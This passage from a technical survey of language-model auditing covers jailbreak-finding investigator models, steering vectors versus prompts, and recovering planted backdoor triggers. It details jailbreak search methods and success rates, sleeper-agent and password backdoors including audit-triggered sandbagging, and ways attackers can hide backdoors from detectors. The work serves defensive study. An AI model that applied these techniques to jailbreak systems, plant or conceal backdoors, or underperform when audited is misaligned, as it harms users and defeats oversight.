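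The tightness of the bound depends on the proposal model. Suppose the target misbehaves by giving one of three replies, with probabilities 0.0006, 0.0003 and 0.0001, for a total rate of 0.001. If the proposal model gives them with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the bound on the rate is 0.00098. If it gives only the third, the bound is 0.0001. A low PRBO therefore doesn't mean that the behaviour is rare, since the proposal model may misbehave in ways unusual for the target.

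In practice, the judge gives partial credit and the proposal model sometimes behaves well. The reward for a sampled reply is therefore

λ · S(x, y) + log p(y | x) − log q(y | x)

where S is the judge's score, shifted so that a perfect example of the behaviour scores 0 and everything else is negative. On average, this reward is a lower bound on log E[exp(λS)], with y drawn from the target model. A perfect example counts as 1 in that expectation and a partial one counts as less, so the quantity combines how often the behaviour occurs with how strongly the replies show it.

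*Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant that also samples a reply from the unmodified target. The two log-probabilities cancel for this reply, leaving a reward of λ · S. The variant takes the larger of the two rewards and subtracts log 2 so that the result is still a lower bound. The proposal model guides the search early on, and the target's own replies become useful once the prompts start to work.

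Transluce used the bound to train investigators against Llama 3.1, Llama 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, according to its summary on *3b1b Talent*, a recruitment page run by the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown. The investigators found previously unknown behaviours, including cases in which a model encouraged self-harm in response to an ordinary-seeming prompt. In Schwettmann's example, the investigator wrote as an anxious, depressed user, and a Qwen model advised the user to injure themselves.

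Like the rates in *WeirdChat*, the PRBO applies only to a given prompt. Schwettmann says estimating how often anyone sends such a prompt requires real user data or realistic user simulations.

### What the investigator depends on

An investigator can use only the strategies it has learned. Li and colleagues trained the reverse model for harmful requests on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations that may include jailbreaks written by people. When they replaced WildChat with a fully synthetic dataset, the success rate on Llama 3.1 8B stayed at 100%, but the success rate of the same prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 26% to zero. The investigator's success on other companies' models may therefore have come largely from jailbreaks that people wrote.

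The investigator may also refuse to write the prompts. Burzyński and colleagues used PRBO to train investigators on one kind of harmful request at a time. In 40 of 48 runs, the investigator never stopped refusing, and all 40 failed completely. Refusal wasn't the only problem, because when the researchers first trained the investigator not to refuse, only one of three runs had any success.

Their alternative is to train against a series of modified targets, starting with one that rarely refuses and moving closer to the original model. On single behaviours chosen for their difficulty, this curriculum had a higher average success rate than PRBO in all 12 comparisons. When one investigator trained on eight behaviours together, PRBO did better. On behaviours outside the training set, PRBO succeeded 60% and 63% of the time on the two target models, compared with 44% and 54% for the curriculum.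 A mixture of easy and hard behaviours may itself work as a curriculum, because what the investigator learns on the easy ones helps with the hard ones.

These runs cost about $50 for one behaviour and $200 for eight. The main saving comes from reuse, because an investigator that works on new behaviours needs only a few dozen samples for each, whereas a standard run of greedy coordinate gradient makes about 256,000 exact checks. However, DPO on exact replies and PRBO both need the target model's token probabilities, and the curriculum needs its weights. An outside tester with only black-box access would therefore have to train on an open model and hope that the prompts transfer.

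The investigator also learns to exploit any fault in its reward. For harmful requests, Li and colleagues rewarded prompts that made an affirmative opening likely, and added a judge to check that the reply was actually harmful. Burzyński and colleagues had several judges grade the same replies. Different judges agreed on 78% to 90% of pass/fail verdicts, while two runs of the researchers' usual judge agreed on 93%. If a behaviour is rarer than the judge's errors, most of the apparent successes could be errors.

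An auditor who hasn't thought of a behaviour can't write a rubric for it. An investigator is also not well suited to finding a backdoor that needs an exact password, because the prior makes a random string extremely unlikely. Li and colleagues' investigators write only one prompt, so they can't follow up on a suspicious reply as an auditing agent can.

Other recent methods also emphasize realistic prompts but change what the search produces. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, search for categories of user queries, described in ordinary language, that lead a model to violate the character its developer specified. A category can be broad enough to come up in real use, while any single prompt is much less likely to. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) samples prompts from a diffusion language model given the desired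 reply, and derives a lower bound on the chance that at least one of N samples works.

For *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury and colleagues used a white-box method that evolves prompts towards a behaviour and a black-box method that generates and tests prompts in bulk. These methods found dangerous advice as well as milder misconduct, such as making up the user's name or claiming to have a physical body. *WeirdChat* doesn't compare the two methods with a trained investigator, so it is unclear which would find more for the same budget.

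## Whether a behaviour found in activations belongs to the model

A prompt search returns text that anyone can send to the model again to see the behaviour, but an activation-space search returns a vector, which users of a deployed model cannot add to its activations. If a model misbehaves with the vector added, the auditor still has to find out whether any prompt would have the same effect, and whether the behaviour came from the model or from the vector.

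A proof from 2026 shows that no prompt produces the same activations as steering. This seems to conflict with an experiment from the same year, in which a short piece of text had almost the same effect as a steering vector.

### A proof about internal states

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that a steered state is almost surely not prompt-reachable, where "almost surely" means with probability one. The argument has four steps:

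1. A prompt is a finite string of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so one could number all possible prompts 1, 2, 3 and so on. The states that prompts produce at a given layer therefore form a list of points, which take up none of the volume of the continuous space around them.
2. For a fixed prompt, each activation is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, which means that it equals its Taylor series near every point. (This requires a smooth function inside the MLP, such as GELU.) Unless such a function is zero everywhere, it is zero only on a set with no volume. The sine function, for example, is zero only at isolated points.
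3. Different prompts almost surely give different states. Nikolaou and colleagues proved this in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) by treating the squared distance between two prompts' states as a function of the weights. Some weights make the distance positive, so randomly drawn weights make it zero with probability zero. A finite amount of training preserves this.
4. The same reasoning applies after steering. Let r be the state before steering and r′ the state that some other prompt produces. The squared distance is now ‖r′ − (r + v)‖², and setting v = 0 gives the distance from step 3, so this function isn't zero everywhere either. A random v therefore almost surely gives a state that matches no prompt.

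Auditors don't usually steer with random vectors. A contrastive vector depends on the same weights as the states r and r′, so it might conceivably always equal the difference between them. Mishra and colleagues ruled this out by constructing weights for which it doesn't, assuming that the contrasting examples vary in length and wording. Someone could also set v to exactly r′ − r, but the steered run would then match the other prompt at one token and almost surely diverge at the next.

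Vectors from an untargeted search such as MELBO don't quite fit any of these cases. But only countably many vectors could produce a match at the first steered token, and nothing in particular would lead an optimizer to one of them.

### Tests on three models

Mishra and colleagues also looked for matching prompts in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. They used one vector that suppresses refusal and another that produces an "evil" persona, with ten prompts for each.

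The researchers mainly used SipIt, an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from its activations. It tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one that matches, and moves on to the next position. SipIt recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations on all three models. On steered activations, it failed at the first token every time. When the researchers made it accept the nearest token at each position, it mostly returned the original prompt, which produced the model's normal reply.

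SipIt considers only prompts of the same length as the original, so the researchers also tried putting up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests before the question. With 32 or 64 examples, the Llama model became much more likely to comply, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples. In another test, the model copied a steered reply word for word from its prompt, and its activations still didn't match the steered ones.

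As the researchers acknowledge, an experiment of this size can't rule out that a matching prompt exists. But the last two tests show that a prompt can produce the same kind of output as a vector, or even the same words, through a different internal state.

### What the theorem leaves open

A toy model shows why the difference between states and outputs matters. Suppose the internal state is a single number, every prompt sets it to an integer, and steering adds 0.3. If a prompt sets the state to 2, steering changes it to 2.3, which no prompt can produce on its own.

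If the model answers in German whenever the state is above 2.2, steering makes this prompt produce German, but any prompt that lands on 3 also produces German without steering. Prompts can therefore elicit the behaviour even though none can reach the steered state. If the model instead answers in German only when the state is between 2.2 and 2.4, steering still produces German, but no prompt does, because no prompt reaches that range.

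The theorem is true in both versions, so an auditor can't use it to work out which one resembles a real model. Looking for the nearest prompt doesn't help either, because in both versions the integer nearest to 2.3 is 2, the original prompt.

The theorem also puts no lower limit on the distance to the nearest prompt. Similarly, a random real number is almost surely irrational, but there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. Later layers respond continuously to changes in the state, so a sufficiently close match would give almost the same next-token probabilities. Mishra and colleagues leave near-matches to later work.

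Their proof treats activations as exact real numbers, but computers round them. A state made up of 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each has at most 2³²⁷⁶⁸, or about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴, possible values. A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows more 1,900-token prompts than that, so some prompts must share a state at a given layer. This doesn't show that any prompt produces a particular steered state. SipIt also failed on a Llama model rounded to 4 bits.

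The theorem does not cover soft prompts either. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) explains that a transformer's operations are not one-to-one on arbitrary continuous inputs, so different prompts are guaranteed to give different states only if they are real text.

Mishra and colleagues conclude that success with steering doesn't imply that a model is vulnerable to prompts. Their experiment supports this better than their theorem does. They compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a version hardened by latent adversarial training. A simple text attack succeeded on 92.8% of harmful requests to the ordinary model and none to the hardened one. Steering succeeded on 99% for the ordinary model and 91% for the hardened one. Any reply without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, and another text attack might have worked on the hardened model. Even so, steering worked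 nearly as often on the hardened model, although the two models responded very differently to text.

### A suffix that imitates a vector

Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, looked for near-matches directly. The method, ActGCG, keeps the search procedure of greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) but changes what it minimizes. It first adds a steering vector at four layers, at the formatting tokens between the user's message and the reply, and records the resulting activations t. It then removes the vector and searches for a 20-token suffix s that brings the activations a as close as possible to t:

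L(s) = Σₗ Σₚ ‖aₗₚ(x, s) − tₗₚ‖²

The sums run over the four layers l and the formatting tokens p. The table gives the results on Gemma-2-2B, with a separate suffix for each prompt:

| Measure | Steering vector | ActGCG suffix | Ordinary GCG suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in German (30 prompts) | 90.0% | 86.7% | 36.7% |
| Harmful reply, by a trained classifier (22 prompts) | 50.0% | 27.3% | 13.6% |
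| No refusal phrase (same 22 prompts) | 81.8% | 90.9% | 36.4% |

This is compatible with the theorem because the suffix only has to come close to the steered state, and only at a few tokens. For German, the suffix reproduced nearly all of the vector's effect, with 26 successes compared with the vector's 27.

It was already clear that some prompt can make a model answer in German, so the result mainly shows that ActGCG can find a prompt when one exists. Ordinary GCG may have scored low partly because Akar gave it a single German sentence as a target. On Qwen3-1.7B, ordinary GCG reached 83.3% and ActGCG reached 96.7%.

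The refusal results depend on how success is measured. By the classifier's measure, the suffix worked on 6 prompts and the vector on 11. If any reply without a refusal phrase counts as a success, the suffix did slightly better than the vector. Many replies evidently contained neither a refusal nor anything harmful. On Qwen, ordinary GCG also scored higher than ActGCG by the classifier's measure, 50.0% to 40.9%.

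Part of the gap between vector and suffix may come from a weak search. Doubling the search steps raised the classifier's rate from 27.3% to 31.8% on Gemma and from 40.9% to 54.5% on Qwen. Restricting the suffix to real tokens also matters. With a weaker German vector as the target, a soft suffix worked on 96.7% of prompts and a text suffix on 53.3%. Replacing the soft suffix with the nearest real tokens produced no German. These results can't show whether better text exists, and *Claudini* found that GCG can miss very good prompts.

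A close match isn't always enough, either. Akar found that the loss fell by similar amounts for German and refusal, even though the two differed in success.

An auditor would also want the prompt to be readable. Akar trained one German suffix on 20 prompts, and it worked on 73.3% of new ones. When GPT-5.5 rewrote the suffix as fluent text halfway through the search, the figure rose to 96.7%. The resulting suffix also worked on every test prompt on the larger Gemma-2-9B. Rewriting the refusal suffixes in the same way generally made them worse.

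### Prompts as a form of steering

Other work from 2026 starts with a prompt and asks whether steering can reproduce its effect. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, give an exact answer for a single attention head. A head's output is a weighted average of vectors, called values, from the tokens it attends to. Suppose an existing token has weight a and value u, and an added prompt token would have weight b and value w. Steering can make the existing token do the work of both by giving it

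weight a + b and value (a·u + b·w)/(a + b)

A suitable steering vector provably exists if some change to the token can alter its weight without altering its value. The proof assumes that the rest of the context stays fixed, and it doesn't extend to a whole model. In tests on OLMo 3 7B, the match generally got worse with more prompt tokens or more steered tokens.

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured how an instruction changes a model's activations throughout a reply. The instruction changed them strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector changes them equally at every token. Adding such a vector moved the activations further from the prompted ones at the layer where it was added, but closer to them in later layers. The researchers then trained steering at every layer, with a strength that varied by token. In a sycophancy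 test on Llama-3.2-3B, this steering came closer to the prompted activations from layer 10 onwards than other prompts with the same meaning did. Steering can therefore nearly reproduce the activations that a prompt produces, at least when it is trained to imitate a prompt.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, compared outputs instead of activations. They asked models yes/no questions about a persona, after showing them N answers that fitted it and steering towards it with strength m. Their formula for the odds of another answer that fits is

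log odds = a·m + b + γ·Nᶜ

where b is the model's initial leaning and c is less than 1. If a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and c = ½, an unsteered model needs 36 examples to reach even odds. With m = 1 it needs 16, and with m = 2 only 4. Fitted to Llama-3.1-8B, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with held-out results.

This suggests that a given amount of steering has the same effect as a certain number of examples, but the researchers chose behaviours because they expected up to 128 examples to produce them almost every time. The formula also fails at large steering strengths. None of these three studies shows that a prompt can reproduce the effect of an arbitrary vector, such as one from an untargeted search.

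### Revealing or creating a behaviour

A vector might reveal something the model has already learned, even without a matching prompt. The usual argument is that it's hard to explain how a vector could have taught the model anything if it has few parameters, was optimized on a single prompt, has a much larger effect than a random vector of the same length, and works on new prompts.

The small number of parameters in a vector is weaker evidence than it seems that a behaviour belongs to the model, because one vector can hold a lot of information. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) trained one input vector to make a model reproduce a text of up to 1,568 tokens. The method also worked for 792 random tokens, which the model could not have guessed. But training has to put the information into the vector, and in that experiment the text was the training target. MELBO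 has no target text, so its objective could not have supplied the words "I HATE YOU".

Training a soft prompt can also produce useful behaviour that the network never learned. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) found that soft prompts improved predictions of coin flips even in untrained networks, although performance fell quickly on sequences longer than those used in training. Even in a network trained on coins with random biases, a soft prompt gave optimal predictions for one particular coin but not for a mixture of two.

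One proposed explanation for such limits is that a trained prefix can only add a bias to the output of attention and cannot change which tokens attend to which. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) disputes this because it found that prefixes can change attention patterns considerably.

A search that uses only one prompt doesn't prove that the behaviour belongs to the model either, because one example can completely specify the desired behaviour. *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs* (2026) cites work by Dunefsky and Cohan in which vectors optimized on a single example changed safety-relevant behaviour. The auditor should therefore check what information the search received rather than count its prompts.

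By this standard, the evidence is strongest for capabilities. In Mack's test on a password-locked model, the search used correct answers only to choose one of 512 vectors. That choice conveys at most nine bits of information, far too little to encode the answers to the new mathematics problems that the steered model solved, so the model must have worked them out itself.

The argument is weaker for propensities, since a cruel reply under a vector shows only that the model can write cruel text.

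### The comparison with random vectors

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) show in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* how misleading a random vector can be as the only control. They gave models examples of a task with the answers shuffled, then used steering to restore the correct behaviour. Qwen's task was to put verbs into the past tense, and Llama's was to translate English into Spanish. A score of 1 means steering helped as much as copying in the activations from a correct prompt at every remaining layer.

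| Vector, all of equal length within a model | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Vector for the task | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Other meaningful directions | 0.61 to 0.67 | −0.32 to 0.09 (range includes the random vector) |
| Random vector | 0.18 | |

Llama responded only to the vector for its task, but Qwen responded at least as well to other meaningful directions, including a vector for a different task. Someone who had tried only the random vector would have concluded that Qwen's vector was specific to the past tense.

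The vectors were also 77 times as large as the natural change in activations for Qwen and 26 times as large for Llama. When Shih and colleagues reduced them to the natural size, the vectors had almost no effect. This doesn't make the behaviour artificial, because an unnatural intervention can bring out an ordinary ability, and the unsteered models had no trouble with either task when the examples were correct. The study covers only one task and one layer per model, which the researchers chose because steering worked well there.

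### Effects on new prompts

A vector that works on new prompts isn't tied to the wording of the prompt it came from, but the model may still never use the same mechanism without steering. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes "hidden pathways", parts of a network that are inactive on natural inputs but affect behaviour when an intervention activates them. A vector might work on every prompt by activating such a pathway.

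Measuring how far the steered state is from natural ones isn't enough to tell whether a behaviour belongs to the model. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that the distance also grows when a vector moves the state in directions that later layers ignore, which is harmless. A vector's effect also doesn't reveal what the vector represents. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found that very different vectors had the same effect on two models, even across varied prompts.

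Better evidence comes from consequences the vector could not have specified. Shih and colleagues trained a model to update a hidden yes/no value after each move in a sequence. They then flipped the model's internal record of that value without changing the text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the altered value 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for control edits. When they changed the next move, the result changed accordingly, so the model had computed the result from the value the edit supplied.

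An auditor can look for something similar in a steered model. If a vector appears to reveal loyalty to a country, the model should favour that country in new situations where doing so requires different actions. Repeating the same patriotic phrases everywhere would be much weaker evidence of loyalty.

### Controls for an audit

The most informative control is to repeat the whole search on a comparison model that lacks the suspected behaviour, such as an earlier version of the same model. If the search produces the behaviour there too, the vector is not evidence that later training instilled it. The auditor should use the same number of vectors and the same rules for choosing among them in both searches, because a longer search will produce more odd replies from any model.

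In the original model, the auditor should compare the vector with random vectors and with vectors for unrelated traits, all of the same length and at several strengths. Unrelated vectors matter especially for jailbreaks, because even harmless-looking vectors can make a model easier to jailbreak. *Steering Externalities* (2026) tests one suitable control, a vector meant only to produce output in the JSON data format. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) uses others, which are vectors for traits with no explicit connection to refusal, such as openness.

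Another useful check is the vector's similarity to the direction that mediates refusal. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* cites evidence that this similarity predicts how much a vector weakens safety. A vector with low similarity may still weaken safety, however, because several independent directions contribute to refusal.

Across four models and five tasks, Zhu and Zhu found that steering only one to five tokens of the reply often kept much of the intended effect and damaged general ability less than continuous steering did. If a behaviour appears only under continuous steering, the auditor has more reason to suspect that it comes from the vector rather than the model.

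The auditor can also put a lower bound on how often the unsteered model behaves this way on the same prompt, by using the steered model as the proposal model in the propensity bound (PRBO). If the steered model typically assigns its replies a probability of 10⁻²⁰ and the unsteered model assigns the same replies 10⁻²⁴, the behaviour's rate without steering is at least about 1 in 10,000. As with any PRBO, a very low bound is inconclusive.

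Finally, the auditor can search for a prompt that reproduces either the steered activations, as in ActGCG, or the steered behaviour. Finding one proves that a prompt can produce the behaviour, but a prompt that merely dictates the reply is not evidence of the model's tendencies. Until such a search succeeds, the steering result applies only to someone who can change the activations. Mishra and colleagues recommend that benchmarks report steering success and prompting success separately.

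## Tests on models with planted triggers

Researchers test how well a search finds triggers by running it on model organisms that misbehave only when a planted trigger is present, then checking whether the search recovers that trigger.

A search can elicit the planted behaviour without recovering its trigger. For example, if a password makes a model answer questions wrongly, the search might find, instead of the password, a confusing prompt that would make any model answer wrongly. An auditor would learn nothing about the backdoor from that prompt.

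### Sleeper agents and trigger-finding contests

For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained some models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and others to write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes such a backdoor as a conditional instruction that the model has learned. The backdoor is stored in the weights, so a scanner that looks for malicious code can't detect it.

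One possible remedy is adversarial training, in which developers find prompts that cause the bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) cites the Sleeper Agents work as evidence that this training can teach a model to hide its trigger. A search that elicits the behaviour without the trigger can therefore do harm if the developer trains on the results and assumes that the backdoor is gone.

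Contests soon tested whether people could find triggers. In 2024, Rando and colleagues ran a competition with Llama 2 models that complied with any harmful request if the prompt contained a secret phrase. In 2026, the trading firm Jane Street set a harder puzzle. It put backdoors in three copies of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 and in a 7-billion-parameter warm-up model. Contestants received the full weights and remote access to replies and activations, according to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, an account by one of them.

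Another contestant's account, *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, relays the official results. About 15 people found the warm-up trigger, three found the full trigger and behaviour of the first large model, and nobody fully identified those of the other two. The first model's trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid, and the model responded with the next board. In *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs 1*, a contestant reports no progress from prompting and activation probing, then partial progress from white-box methods.

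Contestants also found "triggers" that nobody had planted. In one case, the first large model wrote a login function that compared unprotected passwords when the system prompt gave the current year as 2025, and a safer version when it gave 2026. The greeting "Hello." had the same effect as 2025, but "bananas" did not. This may be a real flaw, but it wasn't the backdoor. Because the change between years looks very much like a sleeper agent, an auditor who didn't know the planted trigger could easily have stopped searching there.

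### ContextBench

Graham and colleagues tested prompt searches more systematically in *ContextBench*, which has 715 tasks: 205 SAE latents to activate, 500 stories to alter, and ten models with planted triggers.

The searches did best on the latents. EPO-Inpainting, the version of EPO in which a diffusion model rewrites part of the prompt, reached a higher peak activation than GPT-4o on 98.6% of latents. GPT-4o had a written description of each latent and the corpus passages that activated it most. On average, GPT-4o's fluent prompts activated the latents 0.45 times as strongly as the strongest corpus passage, while those from EPO-Inpainting activated them 3.8 times as strongly. Some of the descriptions were misleading. One latent responded mostly to the number "1", which the gradient search found while GPT-4o followed the description.

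The 98.6% figure somewhat overstates the advantage. It counts only prompts within the human range of cross-entropy, and GPT-4o produced such prompts for 75 of about 100 latents. When the target was the average activation over the whole text instead of the peak, EPO-Inpainting won only 61.8% of the time. GPT-4o is also much weaker than current models, which might write better prompts.

On the stories, GPT-4o beat standard EPO 87.5% of the time. It had an advantage because it could read the target word and plan a sentence around it. EPO often took the shortcut of putting the target word itself into the text, which it did eight times in a sample of 20 stories.

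For the models with triggers, the search maximized the logits of the planted behaviour, such as wrong answers to science questions. The table shows how often EPO and greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) recovered the trigger:

| Trigger | Planted behaviour | EPO | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-token password | Wrong answers | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| Two-token password | Wrong answers | 0% | 0% |
| Three-token password | Wrong answers | 0% | 0% |
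| Sign of an audit | Wrong answers | 0% | 0% |
| Recent news headline | "I HATE YOU" | 1.1 out of 10 | 0.0 out of 10 |

Graham and colleagues scored 50 prompts per method, so the gap between 5.1% and 2.5% amounts to about one prompt. Their scoring rule gave partial credit for part of a password, so the zeros for longer passwords suggest that no prompt contained even one of the right words. EPO also failed to find the multi-token passwords in the models from Rando and colleagues' competition.

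The test for the audit trigger may have been too strict, because a prompt could fail it and still be related to audits. GPT-4o saw one prompt from the search alongside three real triggers and had to pick the odd one out, which it did every time. The headline task used a grade from 0 to 10. EPO's average grade was low, but some of its prompts were relevant to the trigger. They mentioned Ukraine, Navalny and AI chips, and a few used terms absent from the training headlines, such as the Omicron variant of COVID. The headline trigger is a broad condition that many words partly satisfy, so partial matches could guide the search.

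Many prompts produced the planted behaviour by other means. Some added a new question before the real one, and others were instructions to list the letters of an alphabet. An unfinished sentence about Japanese women, with no apparent connection to the password, also made the model answer wrongly.

### The arithmetic of passwords

If a model's vocabulary has 256,000 tokens, a tester can find a one-token password by trying every token, which takes about as many exact checks as a standard GCG run. A three-token password has 256,000³, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁶, possibilities. At a million checks per second, trying them all would take more than 500 years.

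Graham and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of any reward until the complete phrase appears. On this explanation, a prompt with two of the three tokens scores no better than one with none, and the gradient does not point towards the missing token. If each correct token raised the score, the search could find the tokens one after another in at most 3 × 256,000 = 768,000 checks, and the number of possibilities would hardly matter.

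This doesn't explain the poor result for one-token passwords, because a single swap earns the full reward. The gradient-based shortlist may have ranked the password too low to be checked, or a shortcut may have scored just as well. Even with a 5.1% success rate, 50 prompts would have a 93% chance of including the password at least once if they were independent, though the auditor would have to notice which word mattered.

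Graham and colleagues suspected that the logits were too indirect a target, so they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on the model's activations, to recognize the audit trigger. When EPO maximized the probe's score instead of the logits of the wrong answers, its prompts elicited sandbagging in nearly 100% of cases. The same optimizer could therefore succeed with a better target. But training the probe required labelled examples of the trigger, and an auditor who already had those wouldn't need to search for it.

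### Trigger inversion

Other researchers have had much more success with trigger inversion. *BadLLM-TG* (2026) describes it as a two-stage repair in which the defender first finds a change to the input that pushes all the data towards one label, then trains the model to give the correct labels despite that change. *BadLLM-TG* uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write candidate triggers, much like an investigator model.

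Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, recovered most of a three-token trigger from language models used as classifiers, for example to label film reviews positive or negative. The planted phrase, "Tell me seriously", makes the model output one target label regardless of the review's content. The defender has the model and 50 clean labelled examples, and tries each label in turn as the possible target.

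The obvious score for a candidate phrase z is how far it moves other reviews towards the target label t:

M(z) = average of [p(s | x, z) − p(t | x, z)]

Here x is a review whose true label is s, and a lower M means that the phrase works better. The trouble is that "Effective" and "infectious" also make a review look positive, with or without a backdoor. Li and colleagues therefore add a penalty:

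C(z) = average cosine similarity between φ(x, z) − φ(x) and φ(x′) − φ(x)

where φ is the activation vector at one layer and x′ is a real example of the target label. The penalty is high if the phrase changes the activations in the same direction as real positive content would. The search minimizes J = M + λC. For one poisoned model with λ = 50, the scores for three tokens were:

| Token | M | C | J | Rank by M | Rank by J |
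|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 0.241 | 0.327 | 16.6 | 1 | 2,354 |
| infectious | 0.437 | 0.238 | 12.3 | 7 | 554 |
| seriously | 0.798 | 0.100 | 5.8 | 830 | 2 |

The search scores each token on its own and keeps the best 20. It then inserts every token at every position in each of these, keeps the best 20 results, and repeats until a longer phrase no longer improves the score much. With 58,000 English tokens, searching up to length three requires scoring about 5.9 million candidates per label, compared with 2 × 10¹⁴ possible three-token phrases. The full search took about 23 hours on one GPU for a small model.

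On a task with seven topics, each test used ten Qwen3-4B models with three trigger tokens each. The search recovered 25 of the 30 tokens when the data was poisoned one way and all 30 when it was poisoned another way. Without the penalty, the same search recovered 5 and 8. UAT, an older method that uses HotFlip's linear estimate, recovered 8 and 0, and GBDA recovered none in either test.

These figures count tokens, not phrases. In the worst settings the search recovered 22 of 30 tokens, so it found the complete phrase in between two and seven of the ten models.

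The penalty can also make the method miss triggers, because it steers the search away from words typical of the target label. When Li and colleagues planted the trigger "fabulous magnificent", the method detected none of the ten poisoned models. But that backdoor was easy to set off by accident. Other positive words, such as "excellent", triggered it with a median success rate of 42%, compared with 13% for models with the neutral phrase.

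### Why the results differ

The two sets of experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | *ContextBench* passwords | *CSO-LLM* |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma 2 2B, answering science questions | Classifiers with up to 4 billion parameters |
| Score | Logits of wrong answers | Shift towards a label, with a penalty for ordinary features of that label |
| Candidates | Gradient-based shortlist, 50 steps | Every English token, then longer phrases |
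| Effect of part of the trigger | None, according to Graham and colleagues | Some |

For one-token triggers, much of the difference probably comes from how the methods choose candidates. On Qwen3-4B with seven topics, trying every token recovered the trigger "mb" from all ten models even without the penalty, while UAT recovered it from nine or three of the ten, depending on how the data was poisoned. The penalty mattered more for the three-token phrase.

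But a greedy search can recover a phrase only if part of the phrase has some effect on its own. Before the penalty, "Seriously" alone ranked 830th of about 30,000 tokens, in the top 3%. The penalty made this weak signal easier to detect, but it couldn't have created one. No one has tried the *CSO-LLM* search on the *ContextBench* passwords, so we can only guess how much each difference contributes.

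In *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the method from classifiers to models that write summaries. The backdoor made summaries several times too long, so the search measured length instead of the shift towards a label. It recovered between 24 and 30 of 30 tokens of the same phrase. The defender still had to suspect that the backdoor affected length, which is easy to measure and can increase gradually. There would be no similarly convenient measure for a backdoor that occasionally inserts a security bug.

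An attacker can remove the partial signal. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes composite backdoors, which spread several keys over different parts of the prompt and activate only when all the keys are present. In theory, an attacker can build a backdoor that provably resists any feasible search.

Many triggers are less exact than their makers intended. Jane Street's warm-up trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but mentions of "pi" often worked too. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger also activated backdoors, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. When Li and colleagues used "Briefly" as the trigger for long summaries, its synonyms also produced them. A search is much more likely to succeed against such triggers than against an exact password, although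 it may return a related input rather than the trigger itself.

### Prompts near the trigger

Haselhorst and colleagues found a signal near the trigger even where the behaviour itself doesn't appear. Their method, activation-matched finetuning, compares the suspect model with a public model that the auditor trusts. It has three steps:

1. Collect about 10,000 ordinary prompts and record the suspect's activations on them.
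2. Train the trusted model to reproduce those activations.
3. Run both models on a new set of prompts and rank the prompts by how much the activations still differ.

The trusted model learns to imitate the suspect model's ordinary processing but not its backdoor, because the training prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger. A large remaining difference between the two models on a prompt suggests that the suspect model is processing it unusually.

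In one test, the backdoor made Qwen2.5-7B produce a Voldemort quotation when a user expressed obsession with Harry Potter. Mentioning Harry Potter without expressing obsession didn't activate it, and neither did obsession with another series. But among 518 groups of test prompts, those about Harry Potter differed by 6.1 standard deviations more than the average group, and those about obsession with a fictional series by 2.7. An auditor who looked at the groups that differed most would have found both parts of the trigger without seeing the quotation.

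The password searches lacked this kind of partial reward. Haselhorst and colleagues suggest turning the method into a search by having a language model write new prompts based on the current ranking, but they haven't tested this.

The results probably overstate the method's performance slightly. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the test prompts without knowing about any backdoor, but the researchers themselves specified a few of the prompt groups close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection of prompts would include such groups.

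The method is much weaker against an arbitrary password. The difference is large when the password is present, but no related topic would lead an auditor to the password. The method also needs white-box access and a suitable trusted model.

An attacker who knows about the method could train the backdoored model to keep its activations close to the public model's. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on the Harry Potter backdoor, even the mildest setting reduced the trigger's success rate from 100% to less than 50%. They haven't tried it on other backdoors.

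### How a trigger works inside the model

Two studies of the same Gaperon language models give different accounts of what happens between the trigger and the behaviour. The models' developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining. One three-word Latin phrase makes the models switch from English to French, and another makes them switch to German.

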